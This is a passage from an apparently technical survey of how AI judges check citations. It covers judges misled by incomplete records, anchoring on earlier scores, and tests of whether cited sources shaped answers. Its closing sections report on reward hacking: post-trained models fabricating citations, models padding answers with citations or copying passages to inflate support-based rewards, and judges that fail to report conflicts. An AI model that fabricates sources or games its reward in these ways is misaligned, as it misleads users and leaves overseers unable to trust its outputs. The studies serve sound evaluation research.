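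Krumdick and colleagues also gave judges wrong references, but they scored each verdict by whether the response was actually correct. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall kappa with the annotators fell from 0.46 without a reference to 0.21 with a wrong one, mainly because the judges rejected correct responses. Sometimes a judge identified the reference as wrong and graded the response correctly, which Lee and colleagues would count as an error.

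The right scoring depends on the task. When the judge is checking whether a source supports a claim, it should follow the source even if the source is wrong. If it has to decide whether the claim is true or whether a document is still current, it should be able to question the material it is given.

### A record with missing entries

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested the second kind of task, in which judges must detect citations to documents that newer ones have replaced. Developers often give judges a record of replacements, but these records are rarely complete. If a replacement is missing, the record lists the old document as still in force.

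The researchers used Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards and related material. The publisher's index records which RFCs have replaced others and which have only updated them. The researchers chose 48 replacements and wrote four matched answers for each:

| What the answer cites | Date in the question | Correct verdict |
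|---|---|---|
| The replaced RFC | After the replacement | Reject |
| The RFC that replaced it | After the replacement | Accept |
| The replaced RFC | Before the replacement existed | Accept |
| An older RFC that a newer one updated but did not replace | After the update | Accept |

The last two answers help detect judges that use shortcuts. For example, a judge that objects to every old document would wrongly reject both. In an earlier pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 replaced citations, but it also rejected 43 of the 48 citations that were correct on the date in question.

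The judges always received the titles, dates and abstracts of both the older and the newer RFC. The researchers edited the abstracts to remove sentences announcing that the newer RFC replaced the older one, so the judges usually had to infer this. The researchers counted a catch only if the judge gave replacement as the reason for rejecting the citation.

With a correct record, three of the judges caught all 48 replaced citations and the fourth caught 47. These scores are weak evidence of the judges' ability, because a simple program that looked up each RFC in the record would also have caught all 48. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record at random. The program would miss those 24, so a judge could catch them only by using the texts or its own knowledge.

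| Judge | Caught from the texts alone, out of 24 | Caught when the record read "in force" | Caught when it read "no replacement recorded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. With the "in force" line, no judge caught a citation that it had missed without it. In the last column, "no replacement recorded" was true, so an omission alone was enough to make the judges pass citations they would otherwise have caught.

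The researchers repeated the test with a second random set of 24 missing replacements, half of which were also in the first set. Gemini's catches fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5's from 24 to 10, Claude's from 19 to 12 and Gemma's from 17 to 0. These sets are too small to rank the judges reliably. In the pilot, which left out different replacements, Claude had lost only one of its 11 catches.

The judges made no comment on most of the citations they missed, so a user would not have learned that the texts and the record disagreed. This may be partly because the reply form gave the judges no way to report a conflict. When the researchers added that option, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 citations, Gemma for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none. Gemini could evidently detect many of the conflicts it had not mentioned before.

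### What a warning restores

The researchers also kept the incomplete record and changed how they described it. In one version they called it an unverified note from an automated tool, and in another they warned that it omitted some replacements. The table also shows how many of the 48 updated RFCs each judge wrongly called replaced.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
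|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught with the "unverified" label, out of 24 | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| Caught with the "incomplete" warning, out of 24 | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |
| False alarms with the "in force" line, out of 48 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| False alarms with the "unverified" label | 4 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| False alarms with the "incomplete" warning | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| False alarms from the texts alone | 6 | 8 | 9 | 6 |

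Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most or all of their lost catches, although the change for Claude was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Gemma recovered few. The first three judges' false alarms also returned to roughly the level each had reached from the texts alone. Shah and colleagues infer that these judges had switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, rather than weighing both for each citation.

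The false alarms show that judges working from the texts alone relied on resemblance between the two RFCs. They mistook an updated RFC for a replaced one only when its title was nearly identical to the newer RFC's. Gemma caught 29 of 33 replacements with near-identical titles but only 2 of 15 with different ones. Resemblance is a reasonable clue for RFCs, since a replacement often repeats the old title and much of the abstract. It could fail badly for contracts, where an amendment may look nothing like the original agreement.

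The value of the warning depends on how many replacements the record omits. Suppose the record lists 1,000 older RFCs as in force, each with a newer RFC on the same subject, and 20 of them have actually been replaced. At the rates in this test, Gemini would catch about one of the 20 without the warning and raise no false alarms. With the warning, it would catch about 18 but wrongly flag about 120 others. The warning would add more false alarms than catches unless at least one in eight of these RFCs had been replaced.

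### Earlier scores and verdicts

A second judge may also see an earlier judge's verdict. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects the second judge's verdict. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. In one condition, the prompt said the text was a revision and gave its attempt number and a previous score. The researchers had picked that score at random from values below 4, so it contained no information about the text's quality.

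Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, which reduced their acceptance rates by 22 and 14 percentage points. In a closer test on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included a previous score. That last average varied little between previous scores of 1.0 and 3.9, so the exact value may matter little. GPT-4.1 may have treated any failing score as a sign that the text had already been rejected.

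A second experiment used marketing messages that people had labelled for compliance with rules. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 when it judged them afresh, but only 25 when it saw the older model's wrong label. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for each of 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly, its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%.

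Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier verdict had mixed results. On the 219 messages, its accuracy with the wrong labels was 74%, the same as without them. But in a scoring test on one summary, the instruction did not reduce the effect of the previous score. When getting a second opinion on a citation, it is safer to leave out the earlier verdict, because agreement from a judge that has seen it is weaker evidence than it appears.

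Shah and colleagues cite several other 2026 studies in which models followed misleading signals. Liu and Gao found that models checking code for security flaws detected fewer after receiving false assurances from another tool. Yang and others found that AI agents often adopted corrupted tool outputs and rarely warned users. Qian and others found that citation judges can also accept claims that the cited passage does not warrant.

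### When memory wins and when the record wins

These results seem to conflict. GPT-4o often followed its memory instead of the supplied reference, while Gemini and GPT-5.5 followed a supplied record instead of what the texts suggested. This may be because newer models follow supplied material more closely, and GPT-5's results with wrong references fit that explanation.

Differences between models cannot explain everything, because Qwen 2.5 32B often went against the reference in one test and often followed the record in another. In the SciQ test, it rejected 77% of the answers that matched a randomly chosen wrong reference. In the RFC pilot, it caught 22 of the 24 citations with missing replacements, but only 9 when the record listed the old document as in force. In many of the 22 cases it was probably objecting to any old document, but the record still changed its verdicts.

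A better explanation is that the two experiments involved conflicts between different kinds of evidence. The science questions had well-known answers, and a random replacement often made the reference absurd. The status of an old internet standard is much less well known. In the pilot, Gemini identified only 11 of 24 replaced RFCs when shown just the citation. "In force" is also a plausible status for almost any document, and the evidence against it usually had to be inferred from two abstracts. Judges may therefore rely on a strong memory when the reference is implausible, but accept a clear, plausible record when the evidence against it is an uncertain inference.

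This explanation fits the smaller effects that Lee and colleagues found for plausible references and changing facts, but nobody has tested it directly. A direct test would need to vary the strength of the judge's memory and the plausibility of the record separately. Some evidence also counts against the explanation. One of the newer RFCs was titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic", which makes it clear that the older document is obsolete. Gemini caught the citation to RFC 1142 from the texts alone, but missed it when the record read "in force".

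A developer can avoid part of the problem by not showing the judge the record. A program checks the record instead, the judge reads only the texts, and the system flags any citation that either rejects. The published counts show how this would have worked on the 48 replaced RFCs when half the replacements were missing from the record.

| Judge | Caught when given the record as "in force" | Caught when given the record with a warning | Caught by separate checks |
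|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 46 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 47 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 | 41 | 41 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23 | 29 | 37 |

For the first three judges, separate checks would have done little better than the warning. For Gemma, they would have caught eight more replaced citations but also raised five more false alarms on the updated RFCs. With separate checks, the developer can also see when the judge and the record disagree, and send those citations to a person who can look for the missing entry.

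## Tests of whether the cited source shaped the answer

As the Saturn example showed, a model can answer from memory and then add a citation that supports the answer. Wallat and colleagues point out that if the model chooses the citation by matching words, it could also pick an unsuitable page. For instance, it might answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cite a page about the city's nightlife.

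Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from their definition of a faithful citation. If the model relied on a document, changing the relevant fact in it should change the answer or make the model rely on something else. Adding irrelevant text to other documents should not change which document the model cites.

### Copying words into another document

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test in 2024 on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to give cited answers:

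1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase to the end of a document that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered document.

The model repeated the phrase in 63% to 70% of the new answers. Of those answers, 12% cited the altered document when the researchers had chosen it at random. The share was 57% for documents the model had identified as relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

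Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

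The experiment also included a control, which measures how often the model cites the same document when no words have been copied into it. For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero, because the input is unchanged and the model, which always chose the likeliest next word, repeats its original answer. The copied words moved the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages.

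The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the copied words, the model cited all of these passages, because the researchers had selected only passages it cited. Adding the copied words lowered the share cited anywhere in the answer to between 79% and 90%. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the copied claim, the rate was 11% to 20%.

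These rates probably differ from the earlier 57% partly because Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered one and keep the original. The models and counting rules also differed.

Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None moved its citations measurably less often than the original model, and one moved them 3 percentage points more often on the web pages. The study would probably have detected a change of about 7 points. But it gave the agents fixed passages, so they might cite differently when they search for themselves.

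Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, since the passage does contain the words. The test is also weak evidence of where the answer came from, because the model may have taken Ledger's name from the passage about him both times and changed only the citation.

### How one model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the internal process that produces citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran the model on the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They then copied some of the activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to cite.

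For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document stated that it is Kampala. Changing the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. The activations at the point where the model wrote its answer mattered less. Weakening the components involved in citing removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of correct answers. The researchers suggest that the model decides to cite partly by matching names, in parallel with producing the answer.

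But the documents were single sentences, and matching the country's name was enough to identify the relevant one. A model might use more of the text when several long documents mention the same country.

### Changing the fact in the source

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) picked a number, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false number throughout the passages and asked the question again. They classed the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original.

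For example, Qwen2.5-7B dated the first iPhone to 1967 when the altered passages gave that year. But when the researchers changed the date of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* from 1977 to 1952, the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages. The table shows how often each model kept the original number, excluding cases the test could not classify.

| Model | Parameters | Claims from memory |
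|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% |

The four largest models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages.

Small details of the method can change the rate considerably. At first, the researchers changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate also depends on how far the false date is from the true one.

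| Change in the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so the smallest changes give the fairest estimate. Qwen2.5-14B also often gave the false number while warning that it looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

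A more basic problem is that the edit creates a conflict that did not exist when the model first answered. If the model remembers 1977 and the passages also give 1977, it could have answered from either one. If it switches to 1952 when the passages are edited to give that date, this shows that it follows the passages when they contradict its memory, but not that it needed them the first time. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, and it followed the edited passages for 191 of these.

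Deleting a passage can fail to reveal that the model relied on it, because the model may still give the same answer from another passage or from memory. When Abbas and colleagues used the effect of deleting single passages to detect claims the model had made from memory, the average AUROC was only 0.61.

They also tried four small classifiers that check whether a text supports a claim, and none did much better than chance. The researchers consider this inevitable, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That reasoning holds for ordinary answers, but it doesn't explain this result, because the edited passages gave a different number from the claim and a good support check should have caught the mismatch. Leung and colleagues tested judges that rejected at least 86% of claims with planted errors. Such a judge might do well on the edited passages,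 but only because the editing created a mismatch to detect.

The best methods compared the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages. If the model has memorized a fact, the passages change these probabilities little. The comparison requires only two passes through the model, not a new answer, and one version reached an average AUROC of 0.79. But it mainly detects what the model already knows, and the AUROC fell to 0.65 among the numbers that Qwen2.5-7B could give without the passages.

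Whether such a detector is useful depends on the cost of its errors. If missing a claim from memory costs c times as much as a false alarm, flagging helps only when

share of flags that are right > 1 / (1 + c)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are right, and the detector never exceeded 45%. If a miss is three times as bad, more than a quarter is enough. At that ratio, flagging reduced the weighted error total by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B and by less than 8% for every other model.

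### Agents that search for what they already suspect

A search agent chooses its own queries, so its memory can affect the answer before it opens any page. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that in more than half of agents' queries, the key information had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. An agent may suspect an answer, search for it and cite a page that confirms it. That citation could still be faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition if the agent would have changed its answer had the page disagreed.

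*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) offers evidence that retrieval matters more than memory. On 366 questions, agents that found the key evidence answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not. The researchers treat the 2.2% as a limit on how often agents can answer from memory.

The experiments in *LiveBrowseComp* make that interpretation doubtful. Without any tools, six models answered an average of 26.1% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When they could search a collection from which the researchers had removed all the supporting documents, the average fell to 6.2%. Agents that search and find no evidence may therefore fail to give answers they could have produced without searching.

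Memory also helps agents more on some tests than on others. In *DeepStress* (2026), agents correctly answered many questions from HotpotQA, an established set of multi-step questions, even when every relevant document was false. On BrowseComp-Plus, a newer test, the same agents scored close to zero without search.

### What a process log establishes

A process log can rule out some sources. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) points out that a document an agent never saw during a run cannot have influenced that run. A page the agent opened only after writing a sentence cannot have shaped that sentence either. But the model may have read the same document in training, and a log of its searches would not show that.

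*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) used logs to measure how often research systems opened the pages they cited. The table gives the paper's results for one set of research questions.

| System | Links cited | Share opened |
|---|---|---|
| QUEST | 294 | 74% |
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 611 | 28% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 496 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,458 | 2% |
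| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,277 | 1% |
| DR Tulu | 1,082 | 0.5% |

A model may have read text from a page it never opened, because search results also contain text. Luna worked mostly from snippets with a median length of 585 characters. The search tool for the two Claude models returned encrypted page content, so the researchers could not tell how much of it the models received. Conversely, QUEST's high figure overstates how much it read, because when it visits a page, a separate model reads the page and passes on only an extract.

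Logs can also be incomplete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) found that 7% of the citations by GPT-4o models did not appear in their search logs. A judge with only the log cannot tell whether the model visited those pages and the log omitted them, or the model cited them from its training.

Even a complete record of the retrieved text may not show which page a sentence came from. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) compared the first drafts in 54 runs with the material each agent had retrieved, looking for identical web addresses or copied fragments of at least 20 characters. In the median run, these matches linked only about 2% of the draft to a source, and most of the copied fragments were short names that appeared in several sources. This method finds few matches when an agent paraphrases.

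Showing that an opened page influenced the answer takes evidence beyond a log, such as the result of a rerun with the page altered. For a search agent, the rerun would have to keep everything else the same, because the altered page can also lead the agent to run different searches afterwards.

### Tracing an answer to the training text

When a model answers from memory, the answer comes from its training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) looks for the source by searching trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) of training text for exact matches with the model's output. It uses a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the text by the words that follow it. Because the index is sorted, each step of a search halves the part left to check, so finding a phrase among 4 trillion positions takes about 42 steps.

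The search takes little compute once the index exists, but building the index requires the full training text, which most developers do not publish. A match shows that the wording was in the training text, but the model may have learned the fact from a different document, because a sentence such as "Saturn has 146 known moons" may appear on hundreds of pages. A short match may also be a coincidence.

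A missing match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, and for longer pieces of code OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. Paraphrasing a sentence would interrupt a match in the same way.

Influence functions address cause more directly. They estimate how an output would change if the developer removed one document and trained the model again:

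change in output ≈ (1/n) × gₒ · H⁻¹ · g_d

Here n is the number of training documents. The gradient g_d describes how the model's error on the document changes as each weight changes, and gₒ does the same for the output of interest, such as the probability of writing "146". The matrix H describes how sharply the average training error curves around the final weights. Where it curves sharply, the other documents constrain the weights more, so removing one document changes them less.

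For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which training sets to the average of 100 numbers by minimizing half the squared error. The average is 50, and one of the numbers is 150. For that number, g_d is 50 − 150 = −100, while H and gₒ are both 1. The formula predicts that removing the number changes the weight by −100/100 = −1, to 49. Recalculating the average without it gives 48.99.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need the weights, the training documents and a gradient for every document they consider, so checking a whole training collection takes a lot of computation.

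The influence estimate does not prove causation, because it assumes that training has settled at a minimum and that removing the document has a small effect. It can also miss the combined effect of duplicates. If 500 pages give the same moon count, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each may receive an influence near zero even though the model learned the number from them together. Retraining without the document would be a direct test, but it requires a full training run, and removing only one of the 500 copies would still show almost no effect.

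A developer can instead train a model to name its sources. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa and colleagues give every training document an identifier. The model first learns from the documents and their identifiers, then practises answering questions and naming the source's identifier. The researchers use only some of the documents for this practice and test the model on the others to see whether it can name those sources too.

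Users of such a model need no special access, but the developer has to plan for the method before training and prepare the practice questions. The method cannot be added to an existing model without further training. A correct identifier also does not prove where the answer came from. The model generates the identifier like any other reference, so it could produce the answer first and then recall an identifier that fits the topic. If many documents contain the fact, naming one does not show that it mattered more than the rest.

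### What a judge can say about an answer's origin

A judge that reads only the answer usually cannot tell whether the model used a source or its memory. Recent facts are an exception. *LiveBrowseComp* includes 335 questions that depend on facts from the 90 days before it was created, and every model answered fewer than 2% of them correctly without search. If a model's training ended in 2024 and it correctly reports that Saturn has 293 moons, it almost certainly got the number from outside its weights. But the judge has to know when the model's training ended, and even then it cannot tell which page supplied the number.

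Other kinds of access allow more specific conclusions.

| The judge also has | It can establish | It still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| The cited text | Whether the text contains the claim | Whether the model used it |
| A complete process log | Whether the model saw the text before answering | Whether the text changed the answer |
| Reruns with edited sources | Whether the model follows the source over its memory | Whether it needed the source when the two agreed |
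| The model's probabilities without the source | Whether it could have answered from memory | Whether it did |
| The training text | Whether the claim was available in training | Which document taught it to the model |

The developer of the answering model can obtain everything these tests need. An outside judge can edit the sources only if it controls what the model reads. Abbas and colleagues also note that their method needs probabilities that the most capable closed models do not provide.

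## What happens when a judge of citations supplies the training reward

When a judge supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, wrongly passing a citation makes the answering model more likely to write similar ones. In a one-off check, the same error lets one bad citation reach a reader.

In a common training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and the judge's scores are compared within that group:

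advantage = (answer's score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. For example, if the judge gives two of eight answers a score of 1 and the rest 0, each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.58. If one accepted answer cites a paper that doesn't exist and the other is correct, training reinforces both equally.

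A judge's errors do harm only when they favour some answers to a question over others, because subtracting the average score removes any error that raises every answer's score by the same amount. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in the average bias of the judge's scores during training.

The more answers a developer tries, the larger the judge's error on the winner can be. Afrin and Shihab prove that when a developer picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the judge overrates the winner on average by at most

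b + √(2v × ln K)

where b is the judge's offset for the question and v is the variance of its errors, assuming large errors are no more common than on a bell curve. With b = 0 and v = 1, the limit is 2.0 points for 8 answers and 3.7 points for 1,000. Training goes further than picking a winner, because it also changes the model that writes the next answers.

### Two judges with the same F1

The invented judges below each checked 100 good and 100 bad citations.

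| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good citations accepted | 96 | 72 |
| Bad citations accepted | 40 | 5 |
| F1 for good citations | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Suppose the answering model earns one point for each citation the judge accepts. For difficult claims, it can search carefully, find a supporting source 40% of the time, and leave out the rest. Or it can cite a related page that does not support the claim.

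| Average reward per claim | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Search carefully | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Attach a related page | 0.40 | 0.05 |

When the judge is lenient, a model earns slightly more reward by attaching a related page than by searching, but careful searching earns nearly six times as much as attaching a related page when the judge is strict.

These averages may understate the problem, because training can raise the false acceptance rate far above what was measured beforehand. If the 40 bad citations that the lenient judge accepted were all real pages on the right topic, and the 60 it rejected were all invented, the model would learn to cite real pages on the right topic. The judge would then accept nearly all of the model's bad citations instead of 40%.

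Because of the strict judge's errors, the model would learn to leave out claims that require a reader to combine two sentences, or to write only sentences that closely match the source. Suppose that 35 of the good citations support such claims and that the judge rejects 28 of them. If each accepted citation earns a point and each rejected one loses a point, these claims lose 0.6 points on average.

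Leung and colleagues found that their judges differed in this way at similar F1 scores, and recommend measuring this bias before using a judge as a reward. One measure is pass-rate drift, the judge's acceptance rate minus the rate in the human labels. The drift was +18 percentage points for the lenient judge and −11.5 for the strict one.

### Fabricated citations in post-trained models

Developers first train a base model to continue text, and then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Zain Naboulsi tested whether rewards for looking well sourced teach models to invent citations. The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. A third were about well-known works, a third were about obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation.

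The main test used three open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, each in its base version and at three later stages of post-training. None of the 12 versions could search. Each answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

| | Question alone | Asked for at least two citations |
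|---|---|---|
| Base versions | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained versions | 34.2% | 73.7% |

A third prompt called for a long answer without mentioning sources. About 45% of the post-trained versions' answers to it contained fabricated citations, so length alone does not explain the increase.

When asked for sources, the base versions mostly stopped citing anything, so their low rate does not show that they were more careful. The rate also did not fall in every base model. When Naboulsi added three more models, the rate for the base version of Qwen2.5-72B rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. The increase in post-trained versions remained, at 35% to 75%.

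Part of that increase occurs because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a fabricated one. If each citation had an independent 40% chance of being fabricated, an answer with two citations would have a 64% chance of containing at least one fabrication. Across all 15 models, asking for citations multiplied the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained versions as in base versions. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced that ratio to 2.28.

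To test whether a carelessly designed reward could favour this behaviour, Naboulsi trained a scorer on surface features of answers from Tülu 3 models: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked. The scorer had no information about whether the cited works existed. In a test on 3,600 pairs of answers from another model family, OLMo 2, it preferred the post-trained answer in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, with ties counted as half. The scorer was therefore rewarding the number of citations, and plausible-looking details added almost nothing.

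This shows that a reward for the number of citations would favour the post-trained models, but not that their developers used such a reward. The study compared finished models and did not vary the reward during training. Naboulsi acknowledges that instruction-following alone could explain the results, since a model asked for two citations may invent them to comply if it cannot look any up.

Two other findings weaken the reward explanation. First, much of the increase had appeared by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which models learn from example answers without a reward. At that point the odds of fabrication were about 10 times those of the base versions, and after preference training they were 17 times. Second, the increase was no steeper for obscure works, although Naboulsi had predicted that a reward for looking well sourced would have the greatest effect there. The results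 cover small and mid-sized open models and may not apply to the largest commercial models or to models that search.

### A searching judge whose verdicts shifted

The study's fabrication rates themselves depend on an AI judge. A program first looked up each of the 40,840 citations in scholarly and legal databases. A language model with web search then checked the 31,980 that the program had not confirmed.

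On 50 citations that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the database program alone agreed with the labels 46% of the time. Adding the judge raised this to 96%, but calling every citation real would have scored 88%, because most of them were real. On a second sample of 150 citations, which contained more fabrications, the full system scored 72%, compared with 55% for calling every citation real.

On the harder sample, the judge was right in 43 of the 45 cases where it overruled the program and called a citation real. It was right in only 48 of the 60 cases where it called one fabricated. As a source of rewards, it would therefore be fairly strict, rejecting real citations more often than it accepted fabricated ones.

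The weakest part of the system was the database check, which did not involve the judge. Of 20 citations marked as confirmed by the databases, only 12 were real. Naboulsi therefore had the judge recheck 6,852 confirmed citations, and it classified 27% as fabricated. Without this correction, the fabrication rate for post-trained models asked for citations would have been 57% instead of 74%. The increase is large either way, but its size depends heavily on the judge. All the human labels came from one person.

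The judge's behaviour changed during the run. The table divides its verdicts by when it gave them.

| Citations, in order | Judged without any checking | Called fabricated | Called unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 16,500 | 1.6% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Next 7,500 | 12.9% | 49.1% | 13.8% |
| Last 7,980 | 1.1% | 49.8% | 7.1% |

The mix of models, questions and prompts barely changed, so it cannot explain the jump in the second period. The judge later went back to checking as often as before, but its verdicts did not return to their earlier pattern, and the cause remains unknown.

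Once the judge's searching had recovered, Naboulsi had it reassess 250 citations from each of the first two periods to separate changes in the judge from changes in the citations. About one verdict in six changed. Among the citations from the first period, 29 verdicts went from "unverifiable" to "fabricated", but only 3 went from "real" to "fabricated". The judge had mainly become more likely to treat a failed search as proof that a citation was fabricated. Comparisons by period showed no clear sign that this shift affected some prompts or stages of training more than others, although they could have missed small differences.

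In training, the same shift could make a model appear to be getting worse when only its judge had changed. The judge could also start to penalise obscure citations that it had not penalised before. A developer could detect the shift by having the judge reassess a fixed set of labelled citations throughout the run.

### Reading fabrication from inside the model

A judge might need fewer searches if the answering model's activations differed between invented and real citations. Naboulsi tested for such a difference in the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 by training a linear probe on the activations at each citation. On citations from questions not used to train it, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.886.

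A probe trained on general true and false statements did not work on citations. It scored 0.434, within the range of probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. Question difficulty did not explain the first probe's success either, since a probe trained to predict difficulty separated the citations with an AUROC of only 0.52.

The result shows that the activations contain information related to fabrication, not that the model knows a citation is false. The result comes from one small model with compressed weights, and the same imperfect system of databases and a judge produced the labels. Nobody has shown that the probe would keep working if a developer used it as a reward. Training might produce fabrications that the probe could not detect.

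### Paying for the number of citations

Researchers can test a reward's effect more directly by training a model with it than by comparing finished models. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding citations, legal jargon and length regardless of whether the answer was right.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
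| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |
| Gave a yes or no in the required form | 90% | 11% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50% | 7% |

The number of citations rose about tenfold, while accuracy fell sharply. The experiment limited each answer to 256 tokens, and the required yes or no came last, so longer answers often reached the limit before giving it. The drop in accuracy therefore does not show that the model lost its ability to answer. On the roughly 35 questions where the trained model gave an answer, it was right 66% of the time.

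Sahoo and Shenk also checked the format of citations in a smaller test set, looking at whether details such as the volume, year and page were plausible. Every case name they extracted after training passed. They did not look the cases up in a database, so the experiment does not show how many were invented. They also combined three rewards in one run, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The experiment does show that a developer can greatly increase the number of citations without rewarding their accuracy.

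### Paying for support

Rewarding only supported sentences should prevent this, but it creates another shortcut. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that a checking model found supported by those passages. They write it as

reward = s + ρ × (c − s)

where s is the support rate for sentences the model writes itself, c is the rate for sentences it copies, and ρ is the share of sentences it copies. If c is 95% and s is 80%, copying 40% of the sentences earns 0.86 and copying 75% earns 0.91. The reward rises even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

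The table shows what happened to Qwen3.5-9B on one set of questions. "Empty" sentences say nothing beyond what the question already says.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 39% | 74 | 22% | 6% | 46% |
| Support reward | 99% | 73% | 14 | 18% | 0% | 28% |
| Plus a penalty for departing from the original model | 92% | 39% | 60 | 29% | 15% | 42% |
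| Plus a penalty for copying | 92% | 12% | 37 | 67% | 65% | 20% |

All three kinds of training raised the reward but produced answers with fewer of the expected facts. Penalising copying alone led the model to write empty sentences and refuse most questions.

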